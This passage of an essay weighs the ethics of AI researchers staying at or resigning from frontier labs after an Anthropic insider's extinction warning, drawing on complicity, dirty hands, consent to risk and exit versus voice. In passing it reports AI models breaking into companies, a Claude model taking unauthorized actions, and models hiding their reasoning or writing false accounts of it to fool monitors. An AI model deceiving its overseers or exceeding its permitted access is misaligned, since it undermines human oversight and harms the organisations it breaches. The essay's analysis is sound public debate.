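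Researchers can reduce this effect by what they say. When Carlsmith joined, he announced that he did not endorse everything the company did. Hubinger admitted that there is no plan for aligning superintelligence, which hardly promotes the company, though he also lent it some credit by saying it is trying its best.

Stanbury and colleagues consider doctors at fertility clinics that promote "add-ons", extra treatments with little evidence behind them. A doctor who provides them is complicit even if she had no say in the clinic's policy. She is to blame to that extent, but whether she is to blame overall depends on how she responds. She might challenge the policy, reduce her own part in it, or keep providing the treatments while openly explaining why and raising her concerns. By this standard, Marks responded well when he signed the letter calling for a slowdown and publicly explained why he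 stays. A pretraining researcher could sign the same letter, but would find it much harder to reduce his own part without changing jobs.

### Dirty hands

Aid workers sometimes have to give supplies to a warlord to reach people who are starving. Lepora and Goodin (2015) think contributing to a wrong in this way can be the right thing to do and still be wrong in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* traces this idea to Machiavelli. The political theorist Michael Walzer named it "dirty hands" after a play by Jean-Paul Sartre.

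Walzer (1973), in *Political Action*, imagines a politician who has always condemned torture and who wins office by promising to end a colonial war. Rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings around the capital, and a captured rebel leader probably knows where they are, so the politician orders his men to torture the prisoner. Walzer thinks the politician may have been right to give the order, and that he is guilty of a moral crime for giving it. If he is a good man, he will admit his guilt and not merely feel sad about what he had to do.

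Many philosophers deny that this is possible. If torture was the best choice, they say, the politician has done nothing wrong, and his feeling of guilt is at most a useful habit that stops people from breaking moral rules too readily. Walzer answers that someone who believed this would stop feeling guilty. He also points out that people who break a rule for good reasons usually offer excuses as well as justifications. Offering an excuse means admitting a fault, so they must think the rule still applies to them.

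Walzer's most telling example for AI researchers is a firing squad. Officers load some of the rifles with blanks so that no soldier knows whether he fired a fatal shot. If the execution is just, this is a kindness to the soldiers. But suppose a soldier believes the prisoner is innocent and takes part for some overriding reason. If the blanks comfort him, Walzer says, he can't be serious about the prisoner's innocence. "Somebody else would have done it" can comfort a researcher similarly. It may be a good reason to take the job, but a researcher who accepts the extinction warning and loses all unease by thinking this way has probably not thought hard about the warning.

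Unease is not enough, however. Walzer distrusts the leader who does terrible things with a heavy heart, because such a leader decides for himself how much to suffer. He thinks a particular crime should carry a particular penalty, and that other people sometimes need to see the wrongdoer bear it. He also mentions Robert Nozick's suggestion that someone who breaks a moral rule for good reasons may owe reparations. After an extinction nobody would be left to compensate, so an AI company would have to make amends in advance, through something more than its chief executive's private anguish, such as accepting inspection and limits that it does not control.

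Walzer's politician chose a career in which he might face such decisions. Walzer thinks the rest of us probably have a right to avoid jobs that could force us to do terrible things. If he is correct, Coxon was entitled to leave even if he could have done some good by staying.

### Risk without consent

Anthropic has dirty hands only if it breaks a moral rule by building AI, and the most likely rule is that nobody should endanger other people's lives without their consent. Utilitarians have difficulty explaining this rule. Most people think there is a large difference between taking a serious risk yourself to gain some advantage and exposing someone else to it for the same purpose, but utilitarianism, as *Risk Ethics* points out, does not distinguish between them.

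But the rule can't forbid every risk. Anyone who drives to work might kill a pedestrian, and we could do almost nothing if we needed consent from everyone we might harm. Nozick asked how unlikely a harm must be before imposing the risk of it violates no one's rights, and philosophers have not agreed on an answer. We tolerate driving partly because the risk is small, most people benefit from it, and public authorities make the rules. About one American in 8,000 dies on the roads each year. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade averages over 1% a year, which is at least eighty times as high. A risk of that size is surely above the threshold, wherever it lies.

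Hubinger's figure covers AI from every developer, so Anthropic's defenders can say that people face most of this danger whatever the company does. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the risk of catastrophe was 20% if the rivals raced alone and 18% if the careful firm joined them. Suppose 6 of those 18 points come from the firm's own models and 12 from its rivals'. A utilitarian would say the firm has made everyone safer by 2 percentage points, but someone who thinks people have a right not to be endangered would object that it has exposed everyone on Earth to a 6% chance of being killed by its models.

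The defender has a strong reply, which is that each of those people would be worse off if the firm stayed out. Doctors operate on unconscious patients without permission because the operation is in the patients' interest and the doctors can't ask them. If joining the race lowers everyone's risk, perhaps the firm can likewise assume that people would agree.

But the people at risk from AI are awake and can be asked. They might reject the choice between 20% and 18% and want their governments to try for a general stop, which carried a risk of 1%. They would also disagree with one another. A woman with an incurable cancer might accept some risk of extinction for the medical advances that Amodei expects, while a healthy student might want to wait twenty years. A company that guesses their answer is choosing whose wishes to follow, which is normally a government's job.

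Nobody can get the personal consent of eight billion people, so governments may have to consent on their behalf. American officials have heard the warning and let the companies continue, which gives Anthropic more authority than it would have if it worked in secret. But the United States can't accept a risk for people in Brazil or India. Its permission is also worth less if the companies have played down the danger, as Coxon says they have. Hubinger and Marks helped by speaking plainly, because people can't agree to a risk that nobody has told them about. But telling people about a risk isn't enough, because they also need a chance to refuse it before the companies go ahead.

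Karpf makes a related objection to Amodei's plan for pacing the frontier. He believes Amodei has a conscience and means what he says, but still thinks it is a mistake to let the AI industry shape its own regulation. In his view, Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and the company can revise them if they get in its way. He would like regulators to use the powers they already have, and cites Lina Khan, former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, on how much more aggressively the agency could hold AI companies liable for harm.

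He is especially doubtful about the outside evaluators. He argues that Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors fails because banks let supervisors in only when the law makes them. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. In his view, evaluators paid that much by Anthropic's investors would not be independent, and those paid a fifth of it would end up applying to work at the company. He expects a relationship like the one between the energy company Enron and its accountants, Arthur Andersen, who approved its books before it collapsed in 2001.

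The point about legal power is stronger than the one about pay. Bank supervisors earn less than many of the bankers they watch, and some later go to work for banks, but they can be effective because they have legal power. Governments could give AI evaluators the same power. Until they do, evaluators can tell the public what is happening inside Anthropic, which is valuable, but they can't stop it. The auditors promised under the voluntary White House accord have the same weakness.

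Amodei can fairly answer that he has to start somewhere while the American government prefers light regulation. That is a reason for Anthropic to restrain itself, but it doesn't give the company the right to decide how much danger everyone else should face, because a government that fails to use its authority has not transferred that authority to Anthropic.

### Who may blame whom

When the insiders warned about a technology they were building, many people asked what right they had to complain. Suppose a farmer tells his neighbours that a pesticide they all use is poisoning the river. Tests of the water can show whether he is right, regardless of whether he sprays. He may also be sincere, if he thinks that stopping alone would ruin him and leave the river just as dirty. But if he calls his neighbours poisoners, they can reasonably ask what right he has to condemn them for something he does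 too.

G. A. Cohen's *Casting the First Stone* (2006) examines that last kind of challenge. It begins with an Israeli ambassador who said in 2003 that no grievance could justify deliberately targeting civilians. Cohen asked whether someone speaking for Israel was in a position to condemn terrorism, which he did not defend. He described two ways in which critics can lose their standing, meaning their right to blame. They may have done something similar or worse, or they may share responsibility for the act they condemn, for example by leaving the other side with no better option. In either case, what they say about the act can still be true.

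A later reply with the same main title, *Casting the first stone*, applies Cohen's method to Cohen himself. It argues that he lacked standing to condemn Israel because his condemnation was ungrounded and came from anger. Whether it is wrong to kill civilians doesn't depend on either side's standing. People arguing about the AI companies can likewise get caught up in who may speak and fail to examine the danger.

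Ordinary people seem to care about standing. *On the Perception of Moral Standing to Blame* (2025) describes experiments in which participants judged someone who blamed another person for breaking a moral rule. Participants rated the blamer's standing about 30 points lower when the blamer had shown little commitment to the same rule than when the blamer had shown good commitment. The findings can't prove that people are right to react this way to hypocrisy, but they help explain why the insiders' jobs attracted so much attention.

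Some philosophers think a critic's involvement in a wrong matters only because it suggests that the critic doesn't really care about the rule. On that view, complicity need not permanently remove the right to criticise. The farmer could call his neighbours poisoners if he admitted he was one too, campaigned for a ban that would also bind him, and sprayed as little as he could. Similarly, a researcher who stays at Anthropic can criticise OpenAI for racing if she holds her own employer to the same standard.

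Her complicity doesn't make the warning less likely to be true, because its truth depends on how AI behaves and how people build it. If anything, her job gives her better evidence than most outsiders have. Criminal courts hear testimony from accomplices for the same reason, though cautiously. Her complicity also doesn't prove that she is insincere, since she may believe the warning and think she can do more good from inside. Money might still give people a reason to doubt her, but an outside investor with no part in building AI could have the same motive. However, she can't blame others for conduct she excuses in herself, because blaming someone means claiming a moral position over them.

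This objection barely applies to Hubinger's reply to Coxon, in which he gave a warning and blamed nobody. It is a bigger problem for Amodei when he says that the industry lied about AI's risks, unless he means to include his own company where it did the same. Cohen's second way of losing standing could also apply to Anthropic. If Coxon is right that Anthropic provoked the latest race towards recursive self-improvement, its leaders are badly placed to condemn OpenAI for joining in.

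Coxon spent three years doing the kind of work he now condemns. Resigning gave him a better claim to criticise those who continue, because he gave something up and showed that he applied the same standard to himself. Anyone who still thinks he has no right to accuse Anthropic can hear much of the same criticism from Soares, who has never trained a frontier model.

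## What insiders change by speaking and by leaving

The right to criticise a company does not give anyone the power to change it. People who stay at Anthropic often say they can do more about the danger from inside, where they can study the models and argue with the people who decide how to train them. Coxon gave up both when he left, but far more people heard him than had ever heard his colleagues.

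### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman compared leaving an unsatisfactory organisation ("exit") with staying and complaining ("voice"). He had been puzzled that the Nigerian railways kept running badly even as lorries took away their trade. He explained that the customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained the loudest, were the first to switch to lorries. Because the state covered the railways' losses, managers could do without these customers' money and no longer had to listen to their complaints.

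A good argument for staying at an AI company is that managers will face less opposition if the researchers who worry most resign first. Loyalty helps to prevent this, because people who are attached to an organisation put off leaving and try to improve it in the meantime. But Hirschman also thought that complaints work better when managers know that the people complaining might leave, because managers can safely ignore someone who never will.

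Suppose fifty researchers threaten to quit unless their company delays a training run. In this invented example, the delay would cost the company $100 million, and losing all fifty would cost it $500 million. If managers think there is more than a 20% chance that all fifty will leave, the delay is the cheaper choice. A single researcher whose departure would cost $10 million could not win the delay this way, even if managers were certain she would leave.

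A researcher who believes Anthropic could easily replace her can't expect much from threatening to resign. She may still persuade people with evidence, which is how most safety researchers hope to have influence, but that depends on whether managers are willing to listen.

Staff at a frontier AI developer have credibly threatened to quit at least once. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned, and he was back within a week. The episode showed how much power the staff had, although they used it to bring back their chief executive rather than to slow AI development.

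Hirschman also noticed that when an organisation harms everybody, its members can't escape the harm by leaving. Someone who stops buying a bad car no longer has to drive it, but a researcher who leaves Anthropic still has to live with whatever the company builds. The worse such an organisation becomes, the more its worried members feel they must stay to prevent something even worse. Hirschman discussed American officials who opposed the Vietnam War without resigning. Their colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters, whose objections were expected and could be ignored.

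### The July letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of several frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". By September more than 1,300 people had signed it, according to Nolan. They warned that AI might soon improve faster than anyone could understand or control, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development.

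The AI workers wanted to be able to have a pause later, but they did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause".

A copy of the signatory list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, includes Coxon, Hubinger, Marks, Carlsmith and Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic. So Coxon and the colleagues who would answer him had all made the same request six weeks before he resigned.

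*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), reproduces a count showing that 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google's AI division had signed the letter on the first day. The staff totals came from LinkedIn and probably include many people who don't work on AI models, so the shares among researchers may be much higher.

The letter is weak evidence that staff can move an unwilling employer, because the employers agreed with it. Amodei signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories also did not threaten to leave if they got nothing.

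Soares thought the letter's signatories had played down the danger. They opened by saying that AI could create a better future but that this "is not guaranteed". He replied that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, its engineers would not begin by praising the better commutes it might bring. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was soft, but thought this was necessary to get so many senior people to sign. Soares has a point about candour, though a blunter letter with fewer names would have been weaker evidence of what staff at rival companies agreed on.

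That may be the letter's most useful effect. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, wrote in a comment beside his signature that coordination becomes possible once people at companies in China and the United States see that the others also want to slow down. Karnofsky had defended Anthropic on the premise that most developers don't want to. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta have now said publicly that they at least want the option.

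On 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on frontier developers to agree immediately on a common framework for pacing. Their statement, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), repeats the letter's phrase "pace the frontier", which suggests that the letter influenced them. They made this appeal four days before Coxon resigned, so he cannot have prompted it.

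### The summer's training pauses

Both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training that summer, which Nolan describes as partly a response to the growing alarm that had produced the letter. The companies gave other reasons. By 30 July, Altman had said that the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to pause. The day after the letter appeared, Mowshowitz was already citing a podcast in which Altman mentioned the pause, so OpenAI had probably decided on it before the letter was published.

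The pause also covered only some aspects of training, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. The main one was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

According to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. The company told Axios that it needed time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which it tests models (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Yet in mid-August it had said that it would not be required to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest safety report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

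The break-ins alone are enough to explain why both companies paused. The letter did not ask them to stop training, so there is little reason to think it would have stopped any without the break-ins. Worried staff may still have affected how long the pauses lasted and what the companies did with the time. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a source who said that the break-in had begun a wider change in how the companies thought about building larger models safely, and that there was "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers.

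### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI accused the researchers of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

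Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside group OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, they wrote that they feared the company's handling of the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

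Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher might give an evaluator something that company policy forbids while believing that the job requires it. All three had signed the July letter, but so had OpenAI's chief scientist and hundreds of others there, so the three were probably not dismissed for signing it.

Even if OpenAI's dismissals were justified, they could discourage other people from speaking. An employee who has to answer an evaluator's questions now knows she could be fired for a mistake, but OpenAI has not told the public what the mistake was. If it has not told its staff either, their safest course is to say very little. This matters for Amodei's plan to give evaluators the same access as employees, because evaluators learn much of what they need by talking to staff. Anthropic has treated Hubinger differently. More than two months after he publicly said there was no plan for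 aligning superintelligence, Axios still described him as the company's alignment lead.

### Staff doubts about the strongest models

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that, in November, many employees of the two companies no longer believed their employers could safely release their strongest models. Mills relied on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said the models had become difficult, and perhaps impossible, to control in tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

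Because the sources were anonymous and some worked for neither company, the report can't show how common these views are. It does give some reason to doubt Marks's impression that the most senior employees are the most concerned. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared that executives would choose profit over safety. However, these employees may have been judging executives' actions rather than the beliefs Marks was describing.

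Staff were also debating whether to restrict the strongest models to internal use. That would protect the public from some kinds of misuse but do little about recursive self-improvement, which happens inside a company. An Anthropic spokesperson similarly told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and noted that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

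Both companies had taken these steps before the article appeared, so it did not cause them, but arguments inside the companies may have. The public rarely learns who won such an argument, so a successful internal protest can look like a decision managers would have made anyway. A resignation is much easier to see. Public evidence therefore probably understates what people achieve by staying, but outsiders have to take much of that achievement on trust.

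### What resignations have changed

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company had promised 20% of its computing power, until he left in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team after he and its other leader, Ilya Sutskever, left, according to The Next Web. It disbanded its AGI Readiness team when Miles Brundage resigned that October, and in February 2026 it disbanded the Mission Alignment team that had succeeded Leike's.

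This looks like Hirschman's railway, with the most demanding people leaving and the organisation becoming easier to run. But if Leike was right, OpenAI had stopped listening before he left. His resignation also moved safety expertise to a competitor, since he went on working on alignment at Anthropic, where he signed the July letter.

Mrinank Sharma, who had led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, warning that the world was in peril. He left partly to write poetry (Axios, 2026). Other researchers left AI companies or spoke out at about the same time. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that the technology industry was obsessed with the subject but "it hardly registers in the White House and Congress."

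Seven months later, reporters were asking the president about human extinction. Coxon's thread had about 25 times as many views as Leike's post, though Coxon was far less senior. Circumstances unrelated to the quality of his argument helped him. AI models had been breaking into real companies all summer, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. He had also worded his warning so that people could understand it without technical knowledge.

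Colleagues who stayed at Anthropic also helped Coxon. Opponents could have dismissed Coxon alone as a junior employee who had barely settled in, and many would have dismissed Hubinger alone as someone advertising his employer's product, but it was harder to dismiss both. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Coxon told Axios he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Hubinger and Marks still worked with the models and could confirm that Coxon had described their colleagues' fears correctly.

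Hirschman often treated exit and voice as alternatives, since someone who leaves can no longer complain from inside. Here, Coxon's exit gave others an occasion to speak. Hubinger and Marks wrote their posts as replies to him, which makes those posts the clearest effect of his resignation. The thread was already spreading when they replied that night, so nobody can say how far it would have spread without them.

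The political effects are harder to trace. A Pentagon official called the warning a "doom loop", and the president dismissed it too. Constantin reports that members of Congress proposed new rules that week and that the European Union called for global ones. On 16 September, FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026) reported that members of both parties had written to House leaders, urging Congress to respond to "these warning shots" before a true catastrophe. That phrase fits the summer's break-ins better than a resignation. Coxon clearly made more people pay attention to the danger, but it is much less certain that he changed any policy, since state lawmakers had been asking for a slowdown before he spoke.

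His example doesn't show that the next resignation will have the same effect. A second thread making the same claims would be less newsworthy. If Hubinger and Marks had left with him, there might have been nobody of their standing on alignment still at Anthropic to confirm the claims in a third thread.

### When a reason for staying runs out

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool when the war began, helped build the atomic bomb because he feared that German scientists would build one. He left when that reason no longer applied, as he explained in his 1985 essay "Leaving the Bomb Project". He hated the idea of using science to make such a weapon, but thought the Allies could stop Hitler from using one only if they could retaliate with their own. He later judged this reasoning flawed, because the threat might not have deterred Hitler.

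Rotblat joined the American project at Los Alamos in early 1944. He recalled that in March General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Rotblat was shocked, but he stayed because Germany might still have been building a bomb. Late in the year he learned that the Germans had abandoned their effort. He asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

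His departure did not slow the project, and the Americans tested a bomb the following July. Security officers had accused him of planning to spy for the Soviets, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was going. He therefore could not start an argument among those who stayed, as Coxon did.

Many of those colleagues had also joined because they feared a German bomb. Rotblat gives several reasons why they kept working without that fear. Some were curious whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and would object to its use only afterwards. Others worried about their careers. He thought most were content to let someone else decide what to do with their work. Some of these reasons may have been good, but they were not why people had agreed to build the bomb.

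The same thing could happen at Anthropic, where the argument about rivals is even easier to extend. Germany was a single rival that either had a bomb project or did not. If OpenAI agreed to slow down, someone at Anthropic could point to Google, and then to China. A researcher who stays because of rivals should decide beforehand which rivals she means and what they would have to do for that reason to no longer apply.

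### Naming the condition in advance

Anyone who says they are staying for a reason should be able to name in advance what would make them leave. Otherwise they risk falling into the trap that Hirschman described. As a company behaves worse, the need for good people inside it seems to grow, so someone who waits until leaving feels right may never leave.

A useful condition is one that other people could check. Rotblat's depended on a fact about Germany, which someone else could tell him. Amodei's promise to stop depends on what Anthropic's own leaders come to believe, which outsiders cannot check. Conditions for an employee might look like these:

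| Reason for staying | What would end it |
|---|---|
| Rivals will race whatever Anthropic does | OpenAI and Google offer a slowdown that outsiders can verify, and Anthropic refuses |
| My research makes the models safer | The company twice overrides serious findings from my team to keep to a schedule |
| I can speak honestly here | The company punishes someone for answering an evaluator truthfully |
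| The company will stop when it has to | It lets AI develop a successor without the outside evaluators' agreement |

A researcher who sets a condition for resigning doesn't have to treat it as binding. Nobody can foresee everything, and a rigid rule might force her to resign just when she could do the most good. She could instead tell a friend outside the company what the condition is, and agree to explain herself if it is met and she is still there. That would at least make it harder to replace one reason for staying with another without noticing. A group of researchers who shared a condition and told their managers about it would also have the credible threat that the July signatories lacked.

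Few people at frontier developers seem to have said publicly what would make them resign. Neither Hubinger nor Marks did when replying to Coxon. The comments that akrolsmir copied from the July letter are mostly about why the world needs a way to slow AI down, not what would make their writers resign. One Anthropic manager, Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, called building AI smarter than people without knowing how to control it "an insane and suicidal thing to do", but mentioned no plan to leave.

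Carlsmith has come closer to saying what would make him leave, since he counts losing the freedom to write as he wishes as a strong reason to go. Karnofsky has come closest to naming a condition based on the danger itself. He refuses to help build an AI that could do unlimited harm and shows concrete signs of wanting to. By Mills's account, some of the strongest models now deceive the people monitoring them, but Karnofsky has not said whether that would count as a sign, or how capable a model would have to be before he left.

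## How far employment and equity should lower our trust

A researcher considering whether to leave Anthropic may have millions of dollars at stake. So may her colleagues who tell the public how dangerous AI is and how well the company behaves. That money gives us more reason to distrust their defence of the company than their warning, because an employee with shares has an obvious reason to praise her company and a much less obvious one to say that its product could kill everyone.

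### The theory that the warning is marketing

Coxon wrote "This is not a marketing stunt" in a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, but many people thought it was. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes three versions of this suspicion. One is that companies call AI dangerous to advertise it, since an AI clever enough to kill everyone must be clever enough to run a business. Another is that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. The most popular is regulatory capture, in which companies persuade governments that only a few large, well-connected firms can be trusted with AI. Rules that cost millions to follow would barely affect Anthropic but could put a start-up out of business.

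Alexander thinks all of this is clearly false, partly because company leaders were worried before they had companies. In October 2013, when Amodei had no job in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, he was debating the danger of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said in an interview that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety. He hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who suggested that AI developers form a coalition and eventually work with an international body like NATO. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win.

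So Amodei did not invent his fears to sell shares in 2026. He could still have chosen when and how to voice them with a sale in mind. But Coxon says executives sound calmer in public than in private, the opposite of what one would expect from a publicity campaign.

Alexander also argues that the plot would be "incredibly dumb". A bank considering an AI agent wants to hear that it will follow instructions, and Marks said publicly that developers have no robust way to ensure this. A company that hopes to shut out small rivals takes a large risk by telling governments that its own product might kill everybody, because they might respond by banning it. But a company can sincerely fear AI and still lobby for rules that suit it, so Alexander's argument gives us a reason to believe the warning but not to approve of Anthropic's draft bill.

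The warnings may also have harmed the company less than this argument implies. *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic proposed to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. When the sale closed ten days later, Anthropic (2026) announced that investors had bought 1.127 billion at $83. Two months of talk about extinction had evidently not deterred them, though it may not have attracted them either, since they had plenty of other reasons to buy.

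Hubinger could not have known any of this in September, when reporters expected the listing within weeks. A shareholder who cared only about the share price would have been safer saying nothing than announcing that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His financial interest is therefore a poor reason to discount the warning.

### What researchers outside the companies think

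Alexander also replies that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. By his account, over half gave odds of at least 10% that AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and 72% wanted the field to prioritize safety research more. The question about odds also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, so the answers are not estimates of extinction alone.

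The result looks high compared with earlier rounds of the survey, which Grace has led four times since 2016, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In 2022 the typical answer was 5%, or 10% when the question was about losing control of AI. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked what probability people put on future AI advances causing the outcome Alexander quotes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median among the 1,321 people who answered was 5%, while the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures.

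If over half of the 2024 respondents said 10% or more, the median was at least 10%, double the 2023 figure. Researchers may have become more worried, or Alexander's figure may come from the question about losing control, which contains the same phrase and drew higher answers before. In 2023 the share of respondents who gave at least 10% ranged from about 38% to 51%, depending on the wording, so "about half" is a safer summary than "over half".

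Surveys like this also depend on who chooses to answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk* describes a public event at Harvard where the audience's answer to a nearly identical question was around 50% before the speakers began. People who attend an event about extinction are not typical, and researchers who fill in a long questionnaire about AI's future may not be either. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 round and linked it to a movement that, critics say, neglects discrimination, privacy and labour rights. Skill at building AI doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety.

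Other recent surveys are easy to misread as estimates of extinction:

| Survey | Result | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts | 18 of 24 risks each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 | A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses |
| Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* | The median expert gave a 62% chance by the end of 2050 | An AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage |
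| Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* | More than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development | A preference about policy, not a probability |

This evidence doesn't quite show that outsiders are "just as concerned". Hubinger's estimate is above 10% within ten years, while the typical researcher in 2023 gave 5% with no deadline. Staff at Anthropic may be more worried because they know more, or because worried people are more likely to apply there. But thousands of researchers with no shares in Anthropic take the danger seriously, and a marketing campaign by two companies is unlikely to explain that.

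Alexander also cites some well-known individuals. In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton left Google and Yoshua Bengio turned to activism to warn about AI. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. If predicting doom were a good way to sell AI, LeCun would have as much reason to do it as Amodei.

Paul Christiano is a less clear-cut example. Alexander counts him among the people who left, because he quit OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit and later put the chance of doom at 50/50 soon after AI reaches human level. By the time Alexander wrote, Christiano had joined OpenAI's board. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him in September on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He had been worried for years before he joined the board, so joining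 it can't explain his worry. But a list of people who resigned to sound the alarm is a biased sample, because people who leave an AI company unworried don't usually announce it.

### What the staff stand to lose

The defence is different because Anthropic's employees have a financial stake in the firm. Its shares began trading on 19 November, and Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, puts the combined stake of its roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion. That averages about $44 million each, though most must have far less, since early employees usually hold the most. A 1% fall in the share price would cut the average stake by about $440,000, more than the advertised salary for an entry-level job there.

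Few of them have been able to turn much of this into cash. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported in August that the company planned to let existing shareholders sell some stock in the offering, and was considering unusually long lock-up periods, when they couldn't sell the rest. Existing shareholders sold 23.6 million shares, worth almost $2 billion. Even if every seller was an employee, that was less than 1% of the staff's stake. The value of the rest depends on the share price over the coming months, which could fall if Anthropic agreed to a strict limit on its pace.

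Friendship probably matters as much as money. An employee who calls Anthropic irresponsible is criticizing the people she has lunch with. If she has worked there for years, she is also admitting that she may have spent those years making the world more dangerous. Selling her shares would not remove either pressure, but it would make leaving easier. Palazzolo asks whether many employees will now leave in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* Anyone who sells her shares and stays gives outsiders a better reason to think she believes in the company.

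Even if money and friendship had no influence, the people who remain at a company would tend to think well of it. Suppose a hundred researchers honestly assess Anthropic's conduct, and thirty decide that it is irresponsible and resign. A journalist who interviewed the remaining seventy would find that they all approved of the company, but only because those who disapproved had left.

Anthropic acts on the idea that money can distort judgement. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust that elects a majority of the board. The company intends the trustees to be independent and "financially disinterested", which would be pointless if wealth didn't affect people's decisions. The trust is a real but limited safeguard, because the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, and the trustees choose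 directors but don't train models or decide when a test has gone on long enough.

### What Coxon gave up

Coxon told Axios that Anthropic's staff have to work there for six months before their stock vests, or becomes theirs to keep. He left after four months, which Alexander thinks probably cost him millions of dollars. Researchers who had resigned over safety from other companies, mostly Google, had worked there for years, and their shares had presumably vested.

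It seems unlikely that he was trying to damage a competitor to raise the value of the OpenAI equity he still holds. He accused OpenAI of irresponsibility in the same sentence, and the limits he proposed would probably make its shares less valuable.

Coxon's early departure is good evidence that he meant what he said. The attention of a hundred million people is a benefit, but he could not have counted on it, and someone who privately thought Anthropic was behaving well is unlikely to have given up so much to say otherwise. What he gave up doesn't show that he was right. In 1844 some followers of the American preacher William Miller left their crops to rot because they expected Christ to return that October. They were clearly sincere, but they were wrong. To judge Coxon's charge, we have to look at what he saw and how he reasoned from it.

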